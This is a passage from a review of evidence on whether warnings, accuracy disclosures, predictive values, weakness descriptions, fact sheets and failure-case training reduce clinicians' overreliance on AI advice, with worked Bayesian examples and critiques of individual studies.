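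The timing of the warning does not explain the differences well either. Vicente and Matute showed the same warning at the same point in both experiments and got different results. Kıyak and colleagues put the notice next to the advice, where it should work better than on an introductory screen, and found no effect. None of these experiments compared an early warning with a late one while keeping everything else the same.

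Kupfer and colleagues recommend reminding users of possible errors regularly instead of once. They did not test this, and repetition could lead users to ignore the message. Vicente and Matute's sessions took only about 13 minutes, yet the assisted groups in Experiment 3 made more errors on the later pictures than on the earlier ones. Errors increased both with and without the warning, so growing trust in a mostly correct AI is a more likely cause than users learning to ignore the warning.

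A generic warning is therefore most likely to work when users can check the advice quickly and don't already know that the AI makes mistakes. Clinicians can seldom check advice quickly when they are reading mammograms or working through difficult diagnoses. A hospital risks little by displaying a warning, but it has no good reason to assume that the warning will reduce overreliance.

### How often chatbots still show a warning

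A chatbot's warning can be a fixed notice that the company or hospital displays on the screen, as in the trial with medical students, or a disclaimer that the model includes in its answer. Audits usually collect answers directly from the model, without the surrounding app, so they measure only the disclaimers.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if it stated that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model, to 0.97% for the 2025 models.

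They report a similar fall for questions about medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure doesn't fit the rest of their data. One of the four 2025 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, included disclaimers in 26% to 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image. That alone would put the average for the four models near 10%.

Sharma and colleagues also found that models that read images more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers, which the researchers regard as a safety concern. It is a concern if users take a missing disclaimer to mean they needn't check the AI's answer. But extra caution is less useful when the AI is more accurate, so losing a generic disclaimer may matter less for these models than for weaker ones.

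*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), a newer and larger audit, found more varied results. It collected 35,055 answers from 41 models to mental health questions, and 11% of them included a statement that the model was an AI, not a doctor or not qualified to give medical advice. The rate was below 2% for 21 of the models and 91% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, with no clear pattern across developers or generations.

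The same audit found that clinicians get fewer disclaimers than other people. The researchers wrote each case in three versions, as a clinician, a relative or the patient might describe it. Disclaimers appeared in 6% of answers to the clinician's version and 14% of answers to the other two.

Studies that report much higher figures usually count advice to see a professional as a warning. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) found such advice in 97% of 908 answers to patients' questions. Flathers and colleagues found it in 95% of answers to patients and relatives and 66% of answers to clinicians. This advice may well protect patients, but it does little to help a doctor, who is already a professional, decide whether to trust the answer.

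The type of question can also greatly affect how often models include disclaimers. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of questions about low back pain, found health disclaimers in 83% of answers to text questions but only 28% of answers to questions with images. Several leading models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, gave none with images. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy*, GPT-4o included a disclaimer in 96.9% of its answers about hip X-rays, while Sharma and colleagues had found rates of 12% or less for versions of the same model on mammograms. A hospital that wants its clinicians to see a warning should therefore display one itself, because it can't rely on the model to include one.

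## Disclosing an overall accuracy or error rate

An accuracy disclosure tells users how often the AI is right, which a generic warning does not. The simplest kind gives one figure for all cases, such as "80% correct" or "20% wrong". *Misplaced Trust* (2020) noted that researchers had proposed giving users this information but had not yet shown conclusively whether it helps, or whom. The evidence is still thin and comes mostly from students and members of the public. The experiments conflict even on whether a figure makes people accept more advice or less.

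### How a figure could help or harm

Suppose a radiologist thinks a scan is normal and the AI says it is abnormal. How sure the radiologist should be before overruling the AI depends on the AI's accuracy, p. If the AI is equally accurate on normal and abnormal scans, and its mistakes are unrelated to the radiologist's, Bayes' rule (the standard way to update a probability on new evidence) gives:

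odds that the scan is normal after the advice = odds before the advice × (1 − p) ÷ p

If a radiologist thinks a scan is normal and an AI with accuracy p calls it abnormal, the scan is still more likely to be normal only if the radiologist was more than p sure before seeing the AI's answer. The radiologist therefore needs to be more than 80% sure to overrule an AI that is right 80% of the time, and more than 95% sure if the AI is right 95% of the time.

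A radiologist is 90% sure that a scan is normal, but the AI calls it abnormal. If the radiologist believes the AI is right 95% of the time, the chance that the scan is normal falls to about 32%, and the radiologist should defer to the AI. If the radiologist then learns that the AI is right only 80% of the time, the chance is about 69%, and the original reading should stand. The accuracy figure doesn't show which outputs are wrong, but it prevents overreliance here by helping the radiologist judge when to keep a confident reading and when to give up a doubtful one.

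In practice the rule is only a rough guide. The AI and the radiologist may be prone to errors on the same scans, and one overall figure can hide large differences in accuracy between positive and negative results or between groups of patients. Clinicians also need a realistic idea of how sure they are.

Disclosing a high accuracy could do harm by making checks seem pointless. If a radiologist takes two minutes to recheck each output and always catches the AI's mistakes, finding one mistake takes 10 minutes on average when the AI is right 80% of the time, and 40 minutes when it is right 95% of the time. A radiologist with a long list of patients might reasonably stop checking, and would then miss even obvious mistakes.

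A small driving experiment gives some support to this worry. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, put 30 people in a simulator with a self-driving system that was right 100%, 75% or 50% of the time, and described its reliability before each drive. When the system was more reliable, people trusted it more but were less aware of what was happening on the road. Since the system's real performance changed along with the description, the experiment can't show how much of either effect was due to the description.

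People can also underuse a good system. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports an experiment in which 127 people tried to detect a signal with and without a diagnostic aid, and used the aid less efficiently as it became more useful. Disclosing a high accuracy figure might help them by persuading them to follow advice they would otherwise have rejected.

### "20% wrong" and "80% correct"

The most detailed test of disclosing an overall figure is Experiment 1 by Vicente and Matute, which used the same tissue-classification task as their experiments on generic warnings. They randomly assigned 175 university students to three groups. All three read that the AI offered recommendations to help doctors classify tissue samples. One group also read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and the third read nothing about accuracy.

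As in the warning experiments, the AI was wrong on 10 of the 60 pictures, or 16.7%, which the researchers rounded to 20% to keep the message simple. This time it was wrong on the pictures with 40% dark and 60% light cells. The students then worked without the AI. The table shows how often they made errors. The column for correct advice averages the published rates for the five other types of picture.

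| What students read about accuracy | Number of students | Errors when the AI was wrong | Errors when the AI was right | Errors on the same type of picture as in the third column, after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 64 | 13% | 1.6% | 7% |
| "80% correct" | 52 | 20% | 1.2% | 13% |
| Nothing | 59 | 29% | 1.0% | 19% |

The students who read "20% wrong" made fewer than half as many errors as those who read nothing when the AI's recommendation was wrong, and did almost as well when it was correct. Their error rate across all 60 pictures was about 3.5%, compared with 5.7% for the students who read nothing. As with the generic warning, being more cautious caused few extra errors on such an easy task.

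The statistical tests don't support Vicente and Matute's conclusion that emphasising the risk of error worked better than emphasising accuracy, although the averages are in that order. The researchers compared the groups at three points: the first five pictures with wrong advice, the last five, and the five of the same type that came after the AI was off. The only significant difference was on the last five pictures with wrong advice, where students who read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than those who read nothing (p = 0.022). On those pictures, the "80% correct" group did not differ significantly from the group that read nothing (p = 0.262) or from the "20% wrong" group (p = 0.997).

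To show that "20% wrong" works better than "80% correct", a study needs a significant difference between the groups that read the two messages. Only "20% wrong" had a significant effect, but this can happen even when the messages work about equally well, because one comparison can fall just inside the limit for significance and the other just outside it.

The p-values may also understate the effect of the "80% correct" message, because they appear to correct for all 36 possible comparisons among the three groups and three points in the task. If the researchers had compared only the three groups on the last five pictures with wrong advice, the "80% correct" group would also have made significantly fewer errors than the group that read nothing (p ≈ 0.04). This calculation was made after seeing the results, so it is weak evidence. Still, the data fit the idea that either figure helps at least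 as well as they fit the idea that only an error rate does.

The results also don't show that the wording is irrelevant. While the AI was on, the group that read "20% wrong" did seven percentage points better than the group that read "80% correct". A rough 95% interval, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from a 19-point advantage for "20% wrong" to a 5-point advantage for "80% correct". The researchers would have needed about 310 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true seven-point difference.

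Even the overall benefit of disclosing a figure is less certain than it appears from the table. About half of the students had instructions that made the AI's mistakes false positives, and the rest had instructions that made them false negatives. Students made more errors in the false-positive version. When Vicente and Matute took the version into account, the difference between the three groups while the AI was on was no longer significant (p = 0.068). They maintain that their main result stands, and it may, but this was one experiment with a borderline result.

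On the first five pictures with wrong advice, the groups' errors did not differ significantly. On the last five, the students who read nothing made more errors than before, while the other groups' errors stayed about the same. Perhaps the figure stopped students from relying on the AI more as they saw it give one correct answer after another, rather than making them more suspicious at the start.

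The AI was wrong on 20% of the pictures overall, but it always failed on one type and never on the rest, so students could not use the average to work out which advice was wrong. Students who read nothing about the AI estimated its error rate at 22%, close to the true figure, yet they followed the wrong advice most often.

### Whether the wording matters

Psychologists have good reason to expect the wording of a disclosed rate to matter. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment in which people rated a medical treatment as more effective when they read that it had a 50% success rate than when they read that it had a 50% failure rate. They also cite studies in which physicians chose surgery more often when they saw survival rates instead of death rates.

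The results for advice from machines conflict. Lacson and colleagues (2005) had people look for a signal letter among other letters with the help of an automated aid. According to Vicente and Matute, people's use of the aid depended on whether they read that it was 80% correct or 20% incorrect. Septiari and Goedono (2019), in *Does Attribute Framing Exist in Audit Decision Aid?*, described the reliability of an auditing aid to 56 undergraduates in positive or negative terms and also found an effect of wording.

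*The effect of message framing and timing on the acceptance of artificial intelligence's suggestion* (Kim and Song, 2020) found instead that people accepted an AI's suggestion less, and thought it less reasonable, when they were given a figure. People received a positive figure, a negative figure or none, either before or after a first decision. The positive and negative figures had much the same effect. Vicente and Matute describe the task as a desert survival problem, and the messages as "80% accuracy" and a "20% error rate".

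This fits Vicente and Matute's numbers better than their conclusion, since participants shown either figure made fewer errors than those shown none. But in their tissue task, lower acceptance mostly meant rejecting wrong advice. Kim and Song instead measured how far people accepted the AI's suggestion, and accepting less advice from a mostly correct AI may lead to worse answers.

In a disclosure, "wrong in 20% of cases" is a sensible choice over "right in 80% of cases". It is equally true and no harder to write, and no result here suggests that it increases overreliance. Whether it works better is still unknown.

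### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

Users judge an AI by their own experience of it as well as by its stated accuracy. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) measured the influence of each in a set of experiments. Members of the public read about people at speed-dating events and predicted whether each would want to see their date again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer.

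In the first experiment, 1,994 people made 40 predictions each. Some had no information about the model's accuracy, and others read that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, with a reminder each time they saw a prediction. The model's predictions were the same for everyone. Halfway through, each person saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80%.

Before seeing the scores, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than people who had read 60%, 70% or no figure. There were almost no significant differences within either group. People seem to have read the figures as "good" or "not so good" instead of adjusting to each number. Vicente and Matute similarly suggest that their students may have thought 80% was good enough to rely on.

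Before people saw the scores, the stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often they switched. Afterwards, it explained 1.4%, so seeing the scores weakened its effect but did not remove it. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference, though Yin and colleagues caution that stakes as high as a doctor's might make one.

Their second experiment, with 757 people, tested what happens when the model does much worse or much better than 80%. People read that its accuracy was 60% or 90%. That figure still affected how often they followed the model after they saw it score 100%, but had no detectable effect after they saw it score 55%.

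In the third experiment, 1,042 people read that the model's accuracy was 50% or 90%, then saw it score 55%, 80% or 100% on the first 20 predictions. The next 20 predictions were the same for everyone. People followed the model more after seeing it do well, whichever figure they had read. This time, the stated figure still affected how much people followed the model after it scored 55%, probably because 50% and 90% are further apart than the earlier 60% and 90%.

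All three experiments counted how often people followed the model, without separating its right answers from its wrong ones. They show that a stated accuracy can change how readily people accept the model's answers, but not that it helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. A stated accuracy can also mislead. In the first experiment, people who read that the model was 95% accurate followed it more than people who read that it was 60% accurate, although both groups saw the same predictions, 80% of which were right.

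A hospital could create the same problem by passing on a manufacturer's figure that came from easier cases or different patients. Participants in the experiments saw on a screen exactly how the model had scored, but clinicians seldom do, so experience would correct their impression more slowly. A misleading figure could keep its influence for years, since the hospitals that used the Epic Sepsis Model kept using it without recognising how often it was wrong.

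Two studies of deception detection had mixed results. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people trusted a machine's predictions more when they saw any statement of its accuracy, even 50%, though lower figures raised trust less than higher ones. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), people who received guidelines and an accuracy statement did not trust the machine significantly more.

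Stating the AI's accuracy lowered acceptance in the desert task and raised trust in one of the deception studies. In the speed-dating task, the effect depended on the accuracy stated. Prior beliefs may explain part of this difference. If Kim and Song's participants assumed that the AI was nearly always right, learning that it was right 80% of the time would have disappointed them. The speed-dating participants who saw no accuracy figure behaved like those who saw 60% or 70%, which suggests that they expected a much less accurate AI.

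Prior beliefs can't easily explain why disclosing an accuracy of 50% raised trust, since a system that is right half the time may do no better than chance when there are only two possible answers. Perhaps any number makes a system seem tested and official. The effect almost vanished when the researchers explained the 50% as a frequency, giving the number of correct predictions out of a total. "Wrong in about 1 case in 5" may therefore be a safer disclosure than a percentage alone, though nobody in these experiments tested it on clinicians.

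### Trials with clinicians

Very few trials have randomly assigned clinicians to learn an AI's accuracy, and the closest one did not test the effect of the accuracy figure alone. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 420 US physicians in family or internal medicine. The physicians read vignettes about a 33-year-old woman and an imaginary AI tool called MedAssist. In some versions they decided whether to prescribe her an antidepressant, and in others whether to refer her for an assessment of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Whether the tool recommended treatment also varied.

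The researchers also varied how much the physicians read about the tool. A five-sentence description covered how the hospital used the tool and which patient records it drew on. A ten-sentence description added where the developers had built and trained it, what data they had used, and its AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

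The longer description made no significant difference. Physicians who read it rated their confidence in their decision 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale, but this was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (adjusted p = 0.072). When asked whether the tool had improved their confidence or the patient's care, they gave almost the same ratings as the other physicians. The researchers also found no difference in whether physicians chose to prescribe or refer, or in how much they said they relied on their own examination.

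These results provide little evidence about whether disclosing accuracy reduces overreliance. The AUC was disclosed with several other facts, so its effect could have offset theirs or been masked by them. The AUC also measures how well a tool ranks patients, not how often its advice is right. This makes it a poor guide to how much weight a recommendation deserves, and a physician can't use it in the formula for overruling the AI.

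More importantly, the vignettes had no wrong recommendations for physicians to catch. The researchers varied the tool's recommendation to see how physicians responded, but did not score the responses as correct or incorrect. In their main tests, they also checked only for an increase in confidence or perceived effectiveness, because they had predicted that more information would make physicians more positive about the tool. A safeguard against overreliance would often need to make physicians less positive about it.

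Disclosure may reassure people about AI. The same team had earlier found that a slightly more detailed description of an AI tool made patients more comfortable with its use in their care, and the study of clinicians' trust cited by Jackson and colleagues suggests a similar effect. More trust would help clinicians who ignore a good system, as the dermatologists often did, but not those who already accept too much AI advice.

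Other experiments with physicians did not vary the stated accuracy. *Do as AI say* varied whether the advice appeared to come from an AI or a human expert. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* gave no accuracy information and did not say whether the AI had been tested. The paper suggests that participants probably assumed the AI had been tested and was free of errors, which may have led them to follow the AI's recommendations.

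If that guess is right, disclosing a realistic error rate could correct a serious misunderstanding, at least when a system is new. A hospital can first check for this misunderstanding by asking staff how often they think the AI is wrong and comparing their answers with the AI's error rate on local patients.

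## Choosing which figures and known weaknesses to disclose

A hospital that wants to tell clinicians how often an AI is wrong must choose which figure to give them. Overall accuracy is the most familiar, but it can be a poor guide to whether a particular result is right.

### The same AI in two clinics

Suppose an AI checks 10,000 patients for a disease. It flags 90% of those who have the disease (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

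If 100 of 10,000 patients (1%) have the disease, the AI flags 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 990 (10%) of the 9,900 patients who don't have it. Its positive predictive value, the share of flags that are right, is therefore 90 out of 1,080, or 8.3%. Its negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who don't have the disease, is 8,910 out of 8,920, or 99.9%.

Both values change with prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease:

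positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

| Results for 10,000 patients | 1% have the disease | 20% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 90 | 1,800 |
| False flags | 990 | 800 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8.3% | 69% |
| Patients with the disease whom the AI misses | 10 | 200 |
| Share of negative results that are right | 99.9% | 97.3% |
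| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |

Clinicians at two clinics could both be told, correctly, that an AI is 90% accurate. Yet most of its flags could be right at the clinic where the condition is common, while more than nine in ten are wrong at the clinic where only 1% of patients have it. Software that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate at the second clinic, but it would miss every patient with the condition.

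The 99.9% negative predictive value can also mislead. It is high mainly because 99% of the patients were healthy, and the AI still misses one in ten of those who are ill. If a doctor's examination suggests a 50% chance of the disease, a negative result from this AI lowers the chance only to 10%. A hospital that discloses only this figure could therefore encourage omission errors in the patients clinicians have most reason to worry about.

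Manufacturers' figures often come from study groups in which disease is far more common than in a clinic. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, a guide to AI performance figures for radiologists, note that studies submitted for regulatory approval commonly include about as many patients with the disease as without it, because this keeps the studies small. They describe an approved AI for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) with 94% sensitivity and 95% specificity. When 3% of patients have a clot, 63% of its flags are false, compared with about 5% in a study where half of the patients have one.

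The positive predictive value of AI that looks for bleeding in the brain also depends on how common bleeds are among the patients scanned. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis, puts it at 50% to 61% for unselected emergency patients, and higher for groups in which more than a third have a bleed. Hospitals should therefore calculate predictive values for their own patients, and separately for departments with very different patients.

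### Base-rate neglect

Base-rate neglect is the tendency to give too little weight to how common a condition is when judging what a test result means. In the low-prevalence clinic, someone told that the AI has 90% sensitivity might think a flagged patient has a 90% chance of disease, when the chance is 8.3%. Disclosing an accurate sensitivity figure could therefore increase overreliance.

Doctors make this mistake as well. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which physicians reported a test's sensitivity, or the difference between its sensitivity and specificity, when they should have given its positive predictive value. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* (Parisien, Drost and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that gave surgeons eight written scenarios. In one, a CT scan was positive for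 a fracture in a wrist bone that was unlikely to be broken, and only 11% of surgeons gave the low initial probability its proper weight. The survey did not involve AI, but an AI flag poses the same problem.

Of the 142 surgeons who took part, 85% chose the fully correct style of reasoning in at least one scenario. Most were experienced and worked in academic practice. Parisien and colleagues suspect that surgeons in general would do worse.

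One remedy is to do the calculation for clinicians and give them the result as a count, such as "Of every 100 patients this system flags here, about 8 have the disease." Researchers have long proposed such counts to reduce base-rate neglect. The count should be out of flagged patients, because clinicians told that "the system finds 90 of every 100 cases" may still neglect the base rate.

A confident label can undo the benefit of a useful figure. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024) showed 20 Dutch radiologists and trainees AI results for lung scans, each with a predictive value. When the AI called a nodule (a small spot in the lung) malignant with "high confidence", the positive predictive value was 0.38, so the nodule was more likely to be benign. Every participant saw these values, so the study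 can't show whether they helped.

### Same accuracy, different errors

People may rely very differently on two AI systems that are equally accurate but make different kinds of error. Von Felten and colleagues tested this with class imbalance, where some outcomes are much rarer than others in an AI's training data. The AI then tends to predict the common outcome too often.

Researchers asked 46 members of the public in the UK to decide whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants read that colds were very common and dengue very rare in Europe. They judged 60 cases with each of two AI systems, answering once before and once after seeing its advice. One system was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, and the other on data in which about 90% of cases were dengue. The researchers picked the cases so that each system was right exactly half the time.

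With the balanced AI, participants corrected 55% of their wrong first answers after correct advice and abandoned 42% of their right first answers after wrong advice. With the dengue-heavy AI, the figures were 12% and 25%. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the second system's bias and stopped following its advice. This would explain why they changed fewer answers, but not why its wrong advice changed their answers about twice as often as its correct advice did.

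Advice from the dengue-heavy AI raised the odds that people would choose dengue over a cold by more than half, while advice from the balanced AI lowered them by about a fifth. As the session went on, people working with the dengue-heavy AI also increasingly chose dengue before seeing its advice.

The researchers may be right that this is a sign of a biased AI worsening base-rate neglect, but the cases did not follow the base rates in the instructions. With the balanced AI, the three diseases were about equally common, so it is hard to say how often a sensible participant should have chosen dengue. The participants were also not clinicians, and an AI that is wrong half the time is unusual.

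Still, the experiment is a good reason not to rely on one overall accuracy figure. Participants experienced 50% accuracy with both systems, yet they used the advice very differently. Nobody told them about the imbalance, so the experiment does not show whether disclosing it would have helped.

The two systems also show how a developer could get a flattering figure. The dengue-heavy AI was 95% accurate on the data it had learned from, but only 73% accurate on new cases with equal numbers of each disease. The balanced AI scored about 82% on both.

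### Telling users where the AI fails

An AI may do worse on certain groups of patients, poor-quality images, rare diseases or scans from an unfamiliar type of scanner. If it is right on 95% of clear images and 65% of blurred ones, and one image in ten is blurred, its overall accuracy is 92%. A radiologist who knows only this overall figure has no reason to treat blurred images differently.

Under the break-even rule for extra caution, radiologists must gain 19 percentage points of accuracy on wrong advice to offset each point lost on correct advice when images are clear, but only about two points when images are blurred. Telling them about the AI's weakness on blurred images could therefore make them more careful with those images, where caution is more likely to help, without making them reject more advice on clear ones. A generic warning or an overall error rate can't do this because neither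 singles out blurred images.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) ran an early test of disclosing an AI's known weaknesses in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. They recruited 225 online workers to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some with an AI they believed was 90% accurate, and some with the same AI plus descriptions of where it failed.

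Each person judged 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on two of five in one weak group and one of five in another. In the fake-review task, the weak groups were very short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. When an item belonged to a weak group, people given the descriptions saw a note beside it, for example that the AI was 20% accurate for this type of item.

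The descriptions clearly helped people catch errors in only one of the six weak groups, two similar species of woodpecker. People could tell the woodpeckers apart without AI, did worse when they saw the AI's answers, and recovered when they also saw the description. On fake reviews, the descriptions made no significant difference in either weak group. This is surprising because a review could only be real or fake, so anyone who reversed the AI's answer whenever the description gave its accuracy as 20% would have been right 80% of the time.

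People given the descriptions did not start rejecting good advice on the ordinary items, and they did better on these items than people without AI in all three tasks. Cabrera and colleagues argue that the descriptions made people rely more on the AI for these items, but the evidence is weak because people who had the AI without descriptions also did better than people without AI. For reviews and birds, overall accuracy was significantly higher with the descriptions than without AI, but it was not significantly higher than with the AI and no descriptions in any task.

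In a review, Blanchard and colleagues say this experiment improved error checking and appropriate reliance in three domains. That overstates the result, because people caught significantly more errors in only one of six groups.

Later experiments taught people in advance which types of case to watch for. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) used software to find types of case in which people relied on an AI too much or too little, and to describe them as written rules. Participants learned the rules through examples, so this was partly training, and then looked for traffic lights in blurred road photos with help from an AI.

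Those who had learned the rules were right 82.6% of the time, compared with 77.2% for those who had not. They also chose to use the AI's answer more often, on 25.5% of photos compared with 16.5%. Some of the gain may have come from accepting more good advice, but the main results don't separate responses to right and wrong advice.

In a second task, people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, and the rules made no difference. Accuracy was 74.4% with the rules and 75.0% without them. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the AI's written explanations often showed its uncertainty, so the rules added little. People who had not learned the rules but saw a recommendation beside each question to use or ignore the AI were right only 69.8% of the time, though this drop could be due to chance.

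Every participant, including those who never learned the rules, first saw a card listing the AI's accuracy by category. For traffic lights, the AI's accuracy was 90% on images with more than five, 62% on images with one to four and 86% on images with none. The experiment therefore measures what the rules add to such a card and doesn't test whether the card itself works.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, used the multiple-choice task again with a different measure. They asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions. They then taught the participants the descriptions from the earlier study and asked about the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 participants became better at predicting when the AI would be wrong.

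This can fit with the earlier result, because knowing that an AI is probably wrong doesn't give someone the right answer. A clinician in this position could at least order a test or ask a colleague. But the experiment had no control group, and seeing the same questions twice may explain some of the improvement.

Teaching also made some predictions worse. People's accuracy at predicting the AI's failures fell from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on questions about machine learning. It also fell for statistics and, to a lesser extent, anatomy. Stringham and colleagues found that people seemed to have matched these questions to descriptions that didn't clearly apply. A vague description of a weakness may therefore lead clinicians to trust or distrust an AI in the wrong cases.

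The lung-scan study by Ewals and colleagues is the nearest equivalent with clinicians. Before reading any scans, participants took a tutorial on the AI's abilities and pitfalls, with examples of false marks and missed nodules. Their average score on a test about what the AI could and couldn't do rose from 5.7 to 8.6 out of 11, but their trust in the AI did not change significantly.

Half of the participants also answered questions about the AI and received feedback, but this made no significant difference to how they used its advice. The study shows that clinicians can learn an AI's weaknesses quickly, but because every participant had some kind of tutorial, it doesn't show that this improves their decisions.

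### Fact sheets for clinicians

A model fact sheet puts the figures and known weaknesses in one place. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) introduces a one-page "Model Facts" label based on the product information for food and drugs. The label covers what the AI predicts and how it does so, how well it performed and in which patients, how to use it, and when not to.

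The idea came from a question asked during planning for an AI that predicted the risk of dying in hospital. Its developers meant it to prompt early conversations about the goals of care, but someone asked whether it could also help decide who should go to intensive care. The team recalled an earlier model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. Those patients had survived more often because hospitals treated them more intensively. A doctor who used that model to decide who needed less care could have harmed patients with asthma.

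The example label tells clinicians not to use the sepsis model after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or in intensive care without further evaluation. These warnings are easy to act on because a doctor knows which ward a patient is on. Sendak and colleagues also recommend reporting the model's performance in the local population and issuing a new label for each hospital. They consider the AUC no practical help to a clinician who has just received an alert.

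Sendak and colleagues did not test whether the label changes decisions, and wrote that it needed rigorous evaluation. The closest trial is the MedAssist survey, in which a longer description of the tool made no significant difference. That description omitted predictive values and the situations in which the tool fails, so a fact sheet that includes them might do more. For now, a hospital can justify a fact sheet as a reference document, or because the law requires certain information, but not as a proven way to reduce overreliance.

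### What makes a known weakness useful

Clinicians can act on a weakness only if someone has found it, and finding one takes many cases. If a hospital has 20 past patients with a rare disease and the AI detected 16 of them, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. For the rarest diseases and smallest groups of patients, a hospital may have to say that it doesn't know how well the AI works for them.

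Even a well-documented weakness may account for only some of an AI's errors. Stringham and colleagues looked for subjects in which GPT-3.5 got at least one question in three wrong. Among health questions, they found two such subjects, which together contained 37% of its errors, so a user who had learned both perfectly would have had no warning about the other 63%. And when an AI is wrong one time in three on a subject, a user who rejects all its answers there rejects two correct answers for each wrong one. Fact sheets should therefore give the error rate for each weakness and advise clinicians to check the output rather than ignore it.

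Weaknesses also change when the software does. Using the same school maths problems and cut-off, Stringham and colleagues found one weak area for GPT-4o, five for GPT-3.5 and seven for Claude 3 Sonnet. Cabrera and colleagues cite interviews in which developers said fixing one problem could make a model fail in other ways. After an update, an old fact sheet could lead clinicians to doubt advice that is now reliable, or to trust advice that has become unreliable. Hospitals need to recheck the listed weaknesses with each new version and put the version number on the sheet.

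Finally, clinicians have to recognise when a disclosed weakness applies to their patient. They can see that an image is blurred, and look up the patient's age or the type of scanner. But if the AI often misses a rare tumour, they can't know that a scan shows one until they have diagnosed it themselves. Knowing about this weakness helps only if they already suspect the tumour and so give less weight to the AI's all-clear.

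Software can disclose some weaknesses case by case, by showing a note when a case meets a known condition, such as poor image quality, or when the AI gives a diagnosis that it often confuses with another. Cabrera and colleagues recommend short notes that cover only common or serious problems and make clear what the user should do. In their experiment, people saw the right note on every item from a group the AI handled poorly, but the notes helped them catch errors only with woodpeckers, which they could already tell apart.

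## Training clinicians on cases where the AI failed

Failure-case training shows people an AI's errors before they rely on it. The strongest evidence for it comes from experiments published between 2008 and 2012 by researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology, in which engineering students used an older kind of automation. Students who had seen the automation fail coped better with a later failure of the same kind than students who had only been told it could fail. There is much less evidence from medicine, where most ideas for teaching clinicians from AI errors are still proposals.

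### The Berlin experiments

The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, an automated aid normally raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and suggested how to fix it. Students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs, each of which stayed visible for only ten seconds. They also had to do two side tasks at the same time.

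Bahner, Hüper and Manzey published the first training study in 2008, with 24 participants. Some saw the aid give false diagnoses during training, and the others were only told that it might fail. The first group later checked more of the evidence before accepting the aid's diagnoses. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that 21% of the participants still followed the aid when it later gave a wrong diagnosis. That is about five people, too few to show whether the training also reduced commission errors.

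In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested training on missed alarms. All 24 students received a generic warning that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training. The experimenters gave feedback after each 20-minute unit so that nobody would overlook these misses.

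The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled most of them correctly but missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth. The table shows the share of students who made an error each time the aid failed.

| Failure of the aid | Warned only | Warned and trained on missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| First missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
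| Second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |
| False diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The training greatly reduced omission errors at the first missed alarm. Trained students also checked the system more often when the aid reported no fault, 19 times per minute compared with 14 for the warned students. By the second missed alarm the two groups did about equally well, presumably because the warned students had learned the same lesson from the first.

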